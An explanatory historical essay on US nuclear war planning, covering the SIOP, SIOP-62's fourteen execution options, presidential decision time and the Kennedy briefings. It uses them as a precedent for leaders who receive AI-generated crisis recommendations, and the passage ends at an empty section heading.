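# Pre-planned nuclear strike options as a precedent for leaders who receive AI-generated recommendations in a crisis

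## How a US president would choose a nuclear strike

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States' plan for general nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It set out in advance which targets American bombers and missiles would strike, with which weapons and at what times, so that a president who learned of an attack could order a reply within minutes. Only the president could give that order. By law the president had, and still has, a very wide choice, but in practice the forces can carry out at short notice only what military planners have already worked out. This limits how much choice a president has when there are only minutes to decide.

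An artificial intelligence (AI)-generated response package is one or more courses of action that an AI system has produced or ranked, with predicted consequences, for a leader to approve. The leader still makes the decision, but software does part of the work that target planners and briefing officers have done for presidents. This invites comparison with pre-planned nuclear strike options because in both cases a leader with very little time receives finished options and sees almost nothing of how they were produced. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher notes that US policy bars giving the launch decision to a machine, but lists nuclear planning systems among the places where AI is likely to be used in the modernized arsenal.

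### Who wrote the plan, and why in advance

Until 1960, the American commanders who held nuclear weapons planned their own strikes and then tried to reconcile them at conferences. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that President Kennedy heard in September 1961, explains why this failed. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, had about half of the scheduled targets, and regional commanders had the other half. Often more than one commander wanted the same target. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, ordered a single target list and a single plan. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, formed a joint staff to write both. The Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense approved the result that December, and it took effect in April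 1961.

The strike plan was too intricate to draw up during a crisis. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes the first SIOP as essentially a stack of "strike timing sheets", one for each bomber or missile sortie, which fixed how and when each weapon would reach its target so that American warheads would not destroy one another on the way. Planners also routed later aircraft through gaps that earlier weapons were supposed to have opened in the Soviet defenses. The first version took a few months to prepare and the second took eight. Removing a group of strikes on the day of the attack would have disrupted the strikes that depended on them, and Kennedy's briefer warned that there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once the order to execute it had gone out.

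Short warning time was another reason. Planners assumed they would have about 15 minutes' warning of a surprise attack, enough to launch the alert force (the bombers and missiles that crews kept ready) but do little else.

Officers of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska wrote the US nuclear war plan until the end of the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, presidents tried to get them to offer a wider range of choices. But the officers worked without civilian scrutiny, according to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Few people outside Offutt could therefore check whether the options in the plan matched what a president had requested.

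Strategic Command, which now directs the nuclear forces, dropped the name "SIOP" in February 2003, saying that one large integrated plan was giving way to "a family of plans", according to Nukestrat's *U.S. Changes Name of Nuclear War Plan* (2004). The plans still contain prepared options. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Nuclear War Plan Updated Amidst Nuclear Policy Review* assesses that OPLAN 8010-12, a successor plan of July 2012, consisted of strike scenarios worked out beforehand.

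In *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the same federation, Knight-Boyle describes how such options are now developed. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, or keeps a predecessor's. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict, and Strategic Command keeps the options current, for instance by removing a Russian missile silo that no longer exists. A president therefore has some say over the options long before any crisis, when there is time to deliberate, but may not have used it, since the guidance in force may be a predecessor's.

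### From the first warning to the launch order

If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. The data would go to the Pentagon's command center, Strategic Command and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organization. Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer, writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that duty crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to say whether North America is under attack. Knight-Boyle writes that ground radars can detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, and that the same fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both radars and satellites because they work on different physical principles.

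If the crews are confident enough, officers connect the president by secure line to an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and any other advisers they can reach. According to Blair, in exercises and in real incidents involving missile launches abroad, officers often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes the president was alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command.

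That officer briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Blair reports that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the emergency conference becomes a formal "decision conference", which the senior duty officer at the Pentagon runs. Staff there listen in and begin drafting a launch order during the discussion.

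When the president names an option, the Pentagon asks for proof of identity. The president provides it by reading a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the number of the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that release the weapons. Crews in the silo fields check the message against codes in their safes, enter the plan number into their computers and turn their keys. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, but the keys of two are enough to launch them all, and the missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

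Counting backward from the arrival of the warheads gives the number of minutes a president would have to think. A 1975 report by RAND, a research organization that works for the US military, gave "about seven minutes" as the time from a president's decision until Minuteman missiles reach high altitude (published in National Security Archive 2019). Minuteman is the American land-based missile, and its silos would be targets. The timeline below combines that figure with Blair's and Knight-Boyle's for an attack with a flight time of 30 minutes. The two minutes for assembling the conference and the one minute for the briefing are assumptions.

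| Minute | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Russian missiles lift off and satellites register the heat | Knight-Boyle |
| 10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles | Knight-Boyle |
| 13 | Crews finish their first assessment of the combined data | Blair: three minutes |
| 15 | The president and available advisers are on the line | Assumption |
| 16 | The head of Strategic Command finishes the briefing | Assumption; Blair's minimum is 30 seconds |
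| 23 | Last moment for the president to choose and authenticate | Seven minutes before arrival |
| 25 | The Pentagon has sent the order | Blair: a couple of minutes |
| 26 | Minuteman crews complete their checklist | Blair: a little over a minute |
| 30 | American missiles reach high altitude as the first warheads land | RAND figure; flight time |

The president in this example has seven minutes to deliberate, from minute 16 to minute 23, and the schedule has no slack. Officers could give the president more time, but weaker evidence, by assessing the attack from satellite data alone. If they did so by minute 4 and every other step took as long as before, the president could deliberate from minute 7. That would allow 16 minutes, but no radar would have detected a missile during the first three.

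Missiles from a submarine near the coast might take only 15 minutes to arrive. Suppose they are aimed at Washington, crews assess them by minute 4, and a 30-second briefing ends six and a half minutes after launch. The Pentagon needs two minutes to send an order before it comes under attack, so the president has about six and a half minutes to decide. If the missiles could reach the silo fields in the same 15 minutes, the last useful moment to decide would be minute 8, leaving a minute and a half.

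### What the published figures measure

Published accounts of the time available range from two minutes to nearly half an hour, but much of the disagreement arises because the figures cover different steps. Some cover only the launch process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit group, says this takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, while Blair and Knight-Boyle both put the submarine figure at about 15. Blair's "less than five minutes" runs from the president's order to the departure of as many as 400 missiles. NTI's range of 18 to 28 minutes is the half-hour flight time minus the twelve or two minutes for launching. That time must cover detection, assessment and briefing as well as the president's decision.

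Estimates of the president's own share of the time are shorter. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, cites estimates of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Knight-Boyle also gives less than ten minutes, counted from when the president is notified. Blair gave at most ten minutes in The Japan Times (2017) and six or less in the article on launch authority. His figures are consistent if ten is the maximum and six is what remains in the high-threat cases that the article describes. President Reagan also wrote of six minutes in a memoir, but that is one man's recollection, and he did not say when the six minutes began.

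No president has gone through the sequence under real attack, so all of these are estimates based on procedures and exercises. In each, the window is the time between learning of an attack and the last moment an order can take effect as planned. It closes so early because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos and vulnerable command posts. Submarines at sea could fire hours or days later if someone with authority could still reach them.

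### The Football and the decision handbook

A military officer stays near the president at all times, carrying a briefcase officially called the president's emergency satchel but universally known as the "Football". The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) uses declassified records to trace its history to the Eisenhower administration, when aides began to carry emergency proclamations and papers on authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Officers carrying such cases now follow both President Trump and Vice President Vance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*.

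In 1963 the Joint Chiefs added a "SIOP Execution Handbook" for the president to use in a crisis. It summarized the decisions that the plan required, and a section headed "Consequences" was to estimate deaths and industrial damage on both sides. The 1964 edition also set out what the Chiefs would recommend, next to the decisions the president would have to make and the orders that would follow. Because it contained advice written in advance as well as the options, the handbook was closer to an AI system that ranks courses of action than a bare list of targets would be.

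The current version, the "black book", is secret. A Strategic Command officer told CNN in 2015, in remarks that Time reprinted, that the command keeps an identical copy in a safe at Offutt so that its commander and the president can talk from the same pages. Accounts of the satchel's other contents differ. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment, while Blair describes war plans and options but no communications equipment.

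The public knows what the pages look like only from a few people's memories. In the best-known account, Colonel Buzz Patterson, a military aide to President Clinton, compared the choices to a "Denny's breakfast menu", after the American restaurant chain. He told the History Channel that choosing was like "picking one out of Column A and two out of Column B". Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere* reported the remark and explained that President Carter, aware that a president would have only minutes to choose, had ordered the plans drastically simplified. Time, Knight-Boyle and the Atomic Heritage Foundation also repeat the comparison, but it remains one aide's description.

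Theodore Postol, who advised the head of the Navy on weapons technology from 1982 to 1984, told Time that the same book's writers had "sterilized" the options into military terminology, and he wondered how a president would understand them. William Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, complained in a 1980 memoir about the myth that the Football was an "Answer Box". He wrote that it raised as many questions as it answered and that most presidents had shown little interest in it. These recollections come from different decades and perhaps describe different editions, and nobody outside the government can check them. But they agree on a practical difficulty. A book short enough to use in six minutes has to leave out most of what a president would need to judge the options, and presidents would not read a fuller one.

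### Authority to order and ability to order

The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) states that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president but is not in the chain of command. The Secretary of Defense does not have to confirm the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that the president makes the decision alone but needs other people to carry it out.

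A president may lawfully ask for a strike that isn't in the black book of prepared options, and Strategic Command practices "adaptive planning" for that purpose. Knight-Boyle found in interviews with former officials that planners can put together a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly. They can't prepare a strike with hundreds of weapons and new objectives during a crisis, partly because lawyers and planners in three separate offices must still review it. Blair estimates that a planned option takes minutes to execute, while an improvised one takes hours to days. A president with seven minutes to decide therefore has almost no practical freedom to order something else. That freedom could matter a good deal in a slower war, with bombers in the air and advisers in the room.

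A president could also choose to wait, which requires no planner. Dumbacher points out that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and reply afterward with the forces that survive, which would also reduce the danger of answering a false alarm. Defenders of the existing posture, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarizes, argue that having the option to launch promptly does not oblige a president to use it. Blair regarded that freedom as largely theoretical. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Butler is only one source, though he had led the organization in question. Congress took the concern seriously enough to call for a study of ways to give the president more time in the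 defense act for fiscal year 2019. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, is that study.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the defenders describe what a president is permitted to do and Butler describes what the procedure makes easy. A president who wants to wait has to think of that option and stick to it while the head of Strategic Command reads from a list, and public descriptions of that list mention only strikes.

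## What the 1961 war plan allowed a president to change

The US government has never declassified a SIOP, but it has released enough about the first one, SIOP-62, to show what a president could have changed on the day of a war. The fullest sources are the text of Kennedy's September 1961 briefing, the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) and Kaysen's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a paper by an economist on the White House staff. Kennedy could have decided whether and when to attack, and he could have left out some countries or types of target, though the Joint Chiefs warned him that this carried "grave risks". He could not have ordered a small attack for a limited purpose, because the planners had not prepared one.

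### An aim chosen under Eisenhower

The choice of targets came from Study No. 2009, which a government committee's staff carried out under Lieutenant General Hickey. The study compared three target lists for a hypothetical retaliatory attack in 1963: mainly military targets, mainly cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefer told Kennedy that the first two had "certain shortcomings", while a successful attack on the mix "should result in the US prevailing in general war".

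Eisenhower approved the mix on 12 February 1960, according to the briefer, and required at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each target. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* dates the approval to August 1959. Either way, Eisenhower approved the mix well before Kennedy took office. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs turned the study into a targeting policy that directed American forces to destroy the nuclear forces and the main military and government control centers of the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and to attack their major cities and industrial areas.

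Hickey's staff had to judge the three lists "from the standpoint of deterrence" and find the smallest number of targets whose destruction would let the United States prevail. As the briefer described it, their task did not include finding ways to keep a nuclear war small or end one early.

Much of the argument inside the Pentagon was about who would control the targets. In August 1959 General Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put eighteen questions to his colleagues about which categories of target to attack, which agency should write the plan, and whether aircraft carriers and Polaris missile submarines should have a part in it. None of the questions, as the briefer listed them, was about what choices a president should have. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had held fifteen meetings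 with the Chiefs on targeting, a "highly emotional subject" because it affected each service's role. When Gates proposed a solution, he warned the White House in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* that Admiral Burke, the head of the Navy, planned to come and protest.

### From 80,000 targets to 1,060 aiming points

The planning staff started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, a list of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations it considered essential to attack. According to Kaysen's summary, 2,220 of these served the plan's objectives directly, and another 835 were air defenses that bombers had to destroy on the way. Burr describes the remaining 674 as other targets of value and opportunity.

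Many installations stood close together, so planners grouped them into "target islands" and looked for aiming points where one weapon could destroy several, which they called "desired ground zeros". The plan Kennedy heard about had 1,060 aiming points for all 3,729 installations, or about three and a half installations per point. Kaysen gives 1,077 aiming points, and the official history of SIOP-62 gives 1,043, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union. The counts may differ because the staff kept amending the plan as forces and intelligence changed.

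Planners set priorities by dividing about 5,000,000 points among the targets according to importance, and gave the most valuable aiming points to the forces most likely to survive and reach them. The Navy complained that the values suited the Strategic Air Command better than the other commands. More important for a president, the values were the same however a war began, so a Soviet surprise attack and a lost ground battle over Berlin would have led to the same target list.

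### How many weapons to send

For each aiming point, planners estimated the chance that a given weapon would arrive, then added weapons until they reached the assurance they wanted. Assurance meant the probability that at least one weapon would reach the bomb release line, where an aircraft drops its bomb. If each weapon has a probability *p* of arriving, and weapons fail independently, the probability that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table below applies that formula to the average probabilities in Kaysen's summary. The staff's actual calculations were more elaborate, with separate factors for weather, defenses and each weapon system.

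| Delivery system | Chance that one weapon arrives | Weapons needed for 75% assurance | Weapons needed for 97% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft able to attack in any weather | 63.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Missiles | 52.3% | 2 | 5 |
| Aircraft that needed good visibility | 35.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Average of all weapons | 56.8% | 2 | 5 |

Two average weapons give an assurance of 81 percent, which is above Eisenhower's minimum. But SIOP-62 had about three weapons for every aiming point, and its assurance averaged 85 percent according to the Strategic Air Command history and 87 percent according to Kaysen. The planners apparently wanted as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aiming points, according to evidence from the historian David Rosenberg cited in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Reaching 97 percent with average weapons would have required five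 for each point, and nearly three of the five would probably have arrived.

The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific objected that the plan sent several weapons to many targets, and that the staff counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. If the staff had included those effects, fewer weapons would have met the same goals.

The estimates also left out the chance that Soviet weapons would destroy American bombers before takeoff. If half of all weapons had been lost that way, the average chance of arrival would have fallen to about 28 percent, and two weapons would have given an assurance of only 49 percent. Planners tried to guard against such losses by assigning different systems from different bases to the same target. Kaysen mentions one target that was assigned a Jupiter, an Atlas and a Titan missile and three B-52 bombers. A commander who feared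 such losses had a reason to want every available weapon in the first attack and to resist requests to hold some back.

### Strikes that depended on one another

On 14 September 1960, the staff's policy committee approved ground rules for combining the strikes. Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated them in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Planners measured all launch times from a common moment called E-Hour. They had to leave each aircraft spare fuel, so that its crew could speed up or wait at a common timing line and stay clear of other weapons' explosions.

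Missiles would strike first, then aircraft from forward bases, then forces from the United States. The first weapons would open the gaps in the air defenses that later crews needed, a method the briefer called "bomb as you go".

Because of this arrangement, some strikes would have been much easier to remove than others. Canceling an attack on a factory at the end of a route would mainly have spared the factory, but canceling an attack on an air defense site could have endangered every bomber due to fly past it.

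### Fourteen options for one attack

Kennedy's briefer said that the plan had 14 options. These were execution options, versions of the same attack that differed in size according to how long the forces had had to prepare. CINCPAC (1961), the headquarters of the American commander in the Pacific, defined them in its own war plan as "sub-plans" for handling the "timing problems" that arose as more aircraft and missiles became ready to launch.

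Under Option 1, the alert force would leave at once, with 1,004 delivery systems (aircraft and missiles) carrying 1,685 weapons. An hour of preparation would add 95 systems. Option 14 required at least 14 hours of preparation and would use the whole force of 2,244 systems and 3,267 weapons.

Even Option 1 would have struck cities as well as military forces. In Kaysen's summary, the alert force had 480 aiming points, and its targets included 199 of the 295 Soviet urban-industrial complexes on the list and 49 of the 78 in China. Officials estimated that it would kill 37 percent of the Soviet population, compared with 54 percent for the full force, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours.

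Choosing Option 1 also would not have kept the rest of the force at home. According to CINCPAC's plan, the order to execute automatically started preparing all forces that were not yet ready, if that had not already begun. These follow-on forces would hit the alert force's targets again and then attack others. Strategic Air Command historians list the ability to send only the alert force, regardless of how much time there had been to prepare, as one of the flexible features of the next plan, SIOP-63. Kennedy's briefer did not mention this ability when describing SIOP-62.

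The briefer explained that the president would authorize an attack and give any instructions to withhold strikes, and that the Joint Chiefs, not the president, would then choose the option and set E-Hour.

Official histories count 16 options instead of 14, and so does Kaysen. The timetables suggest an explanation.

| Preparation time | Option in Kennedy's briefing | Systems ready | Option in Kaysen's table | Systems ready |
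|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,004 | 1 | 874 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1,099 | 2 | 944 |
| 6 hours | 7 | 1,658 | 7 | 1,394 |
| 14 hours | 13 | Not given | 13 | 1,842 |
| 20 hours | 14 | Not given | 14 | 2,035 |
| 28 hours | 14 | Not given | 15 | 2,244 |
| Full strategic warning | 14 | 2,244 | 16 | 2,338 |

The two lists match up to 14 hours. After that, Kaysen lists separate options for 20 hours, 28 hours and full strategic warning (enough notice to prepare everything), while the briefer gave only one. Merging those three would turn 16 options into 14. CINCPAC's plan seems to have been only partly updated to reflect this change. Its text describes Option 14 as the last, but its table still has the 20-hour and 28-hour entries and labels the final line "16 14", as if someone had replaced one number with the other.

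The merger is an inference that no released document confirms. Kaysen's figures give it some support because they reach 2,244 systems at 28 hours, the same total as the full force in the briefing. The two sources may describe nearly the same force at different dates, with more of it on alert at the later date. The two missing options concerned preparation time, so a president would have had no more choice of targets with 16 options than with 14.

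### What a president could leave out

The plan was flexible in two ways. A president could use it to retaliate or to preempt, and the ballistic missiles had alternative targets for the two cases. A president could also withhold strikes on any or all of the "satellites", the smaller Communist countries allied with the Soviet Union or China, except for strikes on their air defenses. Sparing a satellite completely was possible only if commanders heard early enough before E-Hour to change their plans, and 15 minutes' warning would almost certainly have been too little.

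Kaysen gave figures of about 1.4 million casualties in Eastern Europe from an attack by the alert force and 4 million from an attack by the full force. The option to withhold attacks on the satellite countries could have spared at most that many people there, and fewer if bombers still attacked the air defenses.

SIOP-62 had no built-in way to spare China. According to the National Security Archive, the plan would have subjected China to attack even if it had stayed out of the war. The Archive also reports that, before the plan took effect, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that it did not distinguish between Communist countries that were fighting the United States and those that were not.

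A president could have tried to go further by special order. The briefer said that control over the forces made it possible to hold back attacks on any category of target in any area, such as by ordering no direct attacks on cities. But planners had not designed the attack to work that way. Kaysen quotes General Power, the head of the planning staff, on four alert sorties with 11 weapons aimed at a place whose name censors have deleted. Power said commanders could withhold the sorties until the alert force launched, but only "on a calculated risk basis".

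A president could gain some more time by getting the bombers safely off the ground before making a final decision. Commanders could send them toward their targets under "positive control", which meant that crews would turn back at a set point unless they received an authenticated order to attack. The Joint Chiefs counted the ability to recall aircraft among the plan's flexible features. Once the order to execute had gone out, however, there was no quick way to rework the plan for a different purpose.

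### The Joint Chiefs' case for a rigid plan

The Chiefs defended these restrictions. The briefer argued that if the Soviet Union attacked first, the damage to communications and command would create an "overriding requirement for simplicity", and too many options would cause confusion. Kaysen, who thought the plan much too rigid, recorded that planners also worried a surprise attack might destroy the command system and leave the surviving crews unsure which plan to carry out, a problem that having a single plan would avoid.

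This is a good reason to have one default attack that crews can carry out when their leaders are dead or out of reach, but a much weaker reason to have no other options. SIOP-62 was also the plan for preemption and for crises with more than 14 hours' preparation, when the president and the Chiefs might still have had working communications. Planners had already accepted considerable complexity to launch as many weapons as possible, giving every unit an assignment under every timing option. They could have put some of that effort into preparing a choice of targets.

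The Chiefs also argued that most withheld forces would not survive to fight later. Bombers on the ground were easy targets, and bombers in the air would eventually have to land. Lemnitzer made the same point to the new Secretary of Defense in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, writing that until American forces were less vulnerable, any limits on striking "the enemy's war potential" had to be "responsive to military necessity". Only 80 of the 2,258 delivery systems in Kaysen's inventory were Polaris missiles, which submarines could hide at sea, so a president could not have kept a large, secure reserve in 1961 for threatening Soviet cities later.

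But losing an unused weapon matters only if someone intended to use it. A president who wanted to spare China because it was not at war would have lost little if the bombers assigned to it had been destroyed on their runways. The Chiefs counted such a loss as a danger to "the task essential to our national survival", by which they meant destroying the whole optimum mix of targets. Their argument assumed that the president shared the aim Eisenhower had approved in different circumstances.

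Their last main argument was that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell an attack on military targets from a total one, even if the United States announced that it was sparing cities. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, and many stood near cities. The briefer said fallout and nearby explosions would kill "many millions" anyway, so the distinction between a military and a total attack had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

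The argument is probably right for this target list, because hundreds of very large explosions would not have looked like restraint to the people being attacked. But it depends on the length of the list and on how the weapons exploded, and planners could change both. According to the Strategic Air Command historians, they had already limited radiation in friendly countries by setting many weapons to explode in the air instead of at ground level, although Burr reports that expected doses still exceeded the Chiefs' limits. A much shorter list, such as the one Kaysen was proposing that September, would have avoided some of the difficulty. The Chiefs had shown that removing cities from SIOP-62 would not produce a limited attack, but they had not shown that a limited attack was impossible.

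The briefer also doubted that concentrating on military targets would do much to protect Americans, because the plan already attacked Soviet nuclear forces heavily and some would survive regardless. He said American losses depended most on whether the United States struck first or second. If he was right, the decision that mattered most to American survival was when to attack, and the plan did leave that to the president.

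### Which limits came from the weapons

Some of the rigidity came from hardware, and no policy change in 1961 could have removed it quickly. Bombers were vulnerable on the ground and needed corridors through air defenses. Large thermonuclear weapons could not destroy a base beside a city without harming the city. Communications were fragile. Vice Admiral Parker, a former deputy director of the planning staff, doubted that they would work under nuclear attack and preferred to trust the commander in the field.

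Other limits came from doctrine, meaning beliefs about how a nuclear war would go and what would count as winning it. Kaysen wrote that military planners widely expected the Soviets to attack American cities whatever the United States did, and so saw no need to be selective. He also thought they understood "prevailing" as losing less than the enemy. On that view, a war that killed 30 percent of Americans and 60 percent of the population of the Communist bloc would count as a victory. Kaysen was a critic and may have put their position unkindly. But the briefer told Kennedy that the United States had to attack the optimum mix successfully to prevail, and that the plan was therefore "designed for execution as a whole". The aircraft could have flown to a shorter list of targets, so that requirement came from a judgment about war aims.

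The planning organization added its own limits. Its officers had only about four months to write SIOP-62, so they relied on the Strategic Air Command's existing methods. Power then saw little reason to change them. In February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that the old guidance was good enough for the next plan, and in July he offered to proceed with it if nothing new arrived by August. The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands disagreed and complained that the staff's supposedly improved methods were practically unchanged.

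Power also made it harder for others to test the plan. In August 1961 the Navy sent his staff the results of its own simulation of SIOP-62, in which civilian organizations had taken part. He considered this a possible security breach, stopped his own staff's hand-played war games of the plan and had the information from them destroyed. He also asked the Joint Chiefs to stop other commands' games involving his forces. The Chiefs still let commanders evaluate the parts of plans that directly concerned them but barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans. Pentagon civilians gained some control over nuclear planning only in the mid-1980s (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*).

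The next plan, SIOP-63, roughly shows how much each kind of limit mattered. In October 1961 the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance that required separate attack options for different groups of targets and the ability to spare China. Power's staff, with no increase in its authorized size, finished the plan by working longer days. Kaysen had counted 189 ballistic missiles in September 1961, and the new plan had at least 247, but it still relied mainly on about 1,700 aircraft. So the planners could have offered more choice of targets in the 1961 plan with much the same weapons, if someone had told them to and given them time. They still could not provide a dependable reserve, because SIOP-63 had too few missiles to hold any back. A president directing a selective attack would also have had to rely on communications that might not survive the first Soviet strike.

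## The Kennedy briefings and the first attempt to add options

Kennedy's advisers were criticizing the war plan two months before the Joint Chiefs briefed him on it. In a memo on 7 July 1961, McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote that everyone agreed the plan was "dangerously rigid" and might leave Kennedy "very little choice as to how you face the moment of thermonuclear truth". Bundy suggested that Kennedy ask Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, for a prompt review and, if necessary, new orders. *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear Strike for 1963?*, a 1994 article in The American Prospect, quotes the memo from a book by Fred Kaplan.

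Bundy was writing during a crisis over Berlin. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given the West until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". American plans to keep access to the city open began with ground troops. If the troops failed, the president's next step might be SIOP-62. Documents from the time record most of what Kennedy heard about that plan over the next fourteen months, but some of the best-known details come only from memoirs and interviews.

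### The briefing of 20 July 1961

On 20 July Kennedy and the National Security Council heard the annual report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body that estimated what a nuclear war would do to both sides. Lieutenant General Hickey, who had compared the three target lists for Eisenhower, still directed its staff. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces a censored version of the report's conclusions. The conclusions describe a Soviet surprise attack in the fall of 1963 that begins with submarines firing missiles at American bomber bases. In this scenario, between 48 and 71 million Americans are killed outright, and a month later 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China are also dead.

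The only known notes of the discussion are brief ones that Colonel Howard Burris wrote for Vice President Johnson, who had missed the meeting. According to Burris, Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, promised to answer in private. Kennedy also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that it would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles.

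The American Prospect article that first published these notes concluded that military and intelligence leaders had presented plans for an American surprise attack. The notes mention a surprise attack in late 1963 without naming the attacker, and the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. The National Security Archive's editors disagree, saying that the subcommittee analyzed possible wars while other offices wrote the war plans, and that the 1961 report concerned the usual scenario of a Soviet attack followed by American retaliation.

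The Archive has the better evidence, because it obtained the report's own summary after the article appeared. Burris's notes also fit the Archive's account, since Kennedy is unlikely to have asked whether anyone had assessed a preemptive attack if he had just heard one assessed. Dulles's answer also makes sense if the attack being assessed was a Soviet one. A September 1961 intelligence estimate, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, credited the Soviet Union with 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963.

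Kennedy did discuss using nuclear weapons first. An aide's memorandum in the same Office of the Historian volume records that on 27 July he told the Chiefs he thought it was critical in a European war to be able to use nuclear weapons "at a crucial moment before they use ...". He asked whether he could make that decision without the enemy finding out.

No known document from 1961 confirms Kennedy's most famous comment on nuclear war, "And we call ourselves the human race." Bundy wrote in a later book that Kennedy said it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in the summer of 1961, after a briefing on the "net assessment" of a general nuclear war. Rusk repeated the remark in his 1990 memoir but dated the briefing to shortly after the administration took office. The biographer Richard Reeves put the remark in September. Bundy's description best fits the meeting of 20 July, and the National Security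 Archive also says that Kennedy "may have" made the remark then. Rusk may have been the only person who heard it.

McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave another, less reliable account. He remembered an Air Force general presenting the report as if to a kindergarten class, and Kennedy walking out in the middle. "We never had another one," Gilpatric said. But Kennedy attended further Net Evaluation briefings in 1962 and 1963. Hickey was also an Army general, and an Air Force general did not replace him until 1962. Gilpatric may have combined memories of two occasions. Burris's notes suggest that Kennedy did not walk out in July 1961, since they record him asking several questions and then ordering everyone to keep even the subject of the meeting secret.

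### Kaysen's case against using SIOP-62 over Berlin

On 17 July Carl Kaysen, the economist on Bundy's staff, spoke by phone with Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official. Kaysen's note of the call, in the Office of the Historian volume, records that McNamara did not want to push a new statement of nuclear policy because he expected six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon. Under the draft statement, the president was to have by 1 November an additional option in SIOP-62 to destroy the enemy's main military forces while limiting harm to civilians. Rowen thought Kaysen should try to get Kennedy to focus on the problem.

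On 5 September, Kaysen sent a memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. One of his objections to SIOP-62 concerned false alarms. He expected that if the Berlin crisis lasted for months, some Soviet action would eventually look enough like an attack for the United States to launch its bombers. The first wave would fly for about six hours before reaching the line where crews needed an order to continue. If Kennedy recalled them there, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. Meanwhile another 22 percent of the full force would already have launched. The aircraft still in reserve might have the wrong targets, because planners had assumed that the alert force would strike first.

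Kaysen worried that the Soviets could exploit this weakness with a feint. Positive control gave a president time to reconsider after the bombers took off, but Kaysen also feared that American leaders would by then tend to reject any evidence that the alarm was false. Recalling the bombers would leave the United States temporarily weaker in the same situation that had caused the alarm.

Kaysen also objected that a war over Berlin would probably begin with ground fighting. He asked whether an attack expected to kill more than a third of the Soviet population was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack". An operation that large would also alert the Soviets as it began, and he thought they would then certainly retaliate, most likely against American and European cities.

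### The smaller attack and its uncertainties

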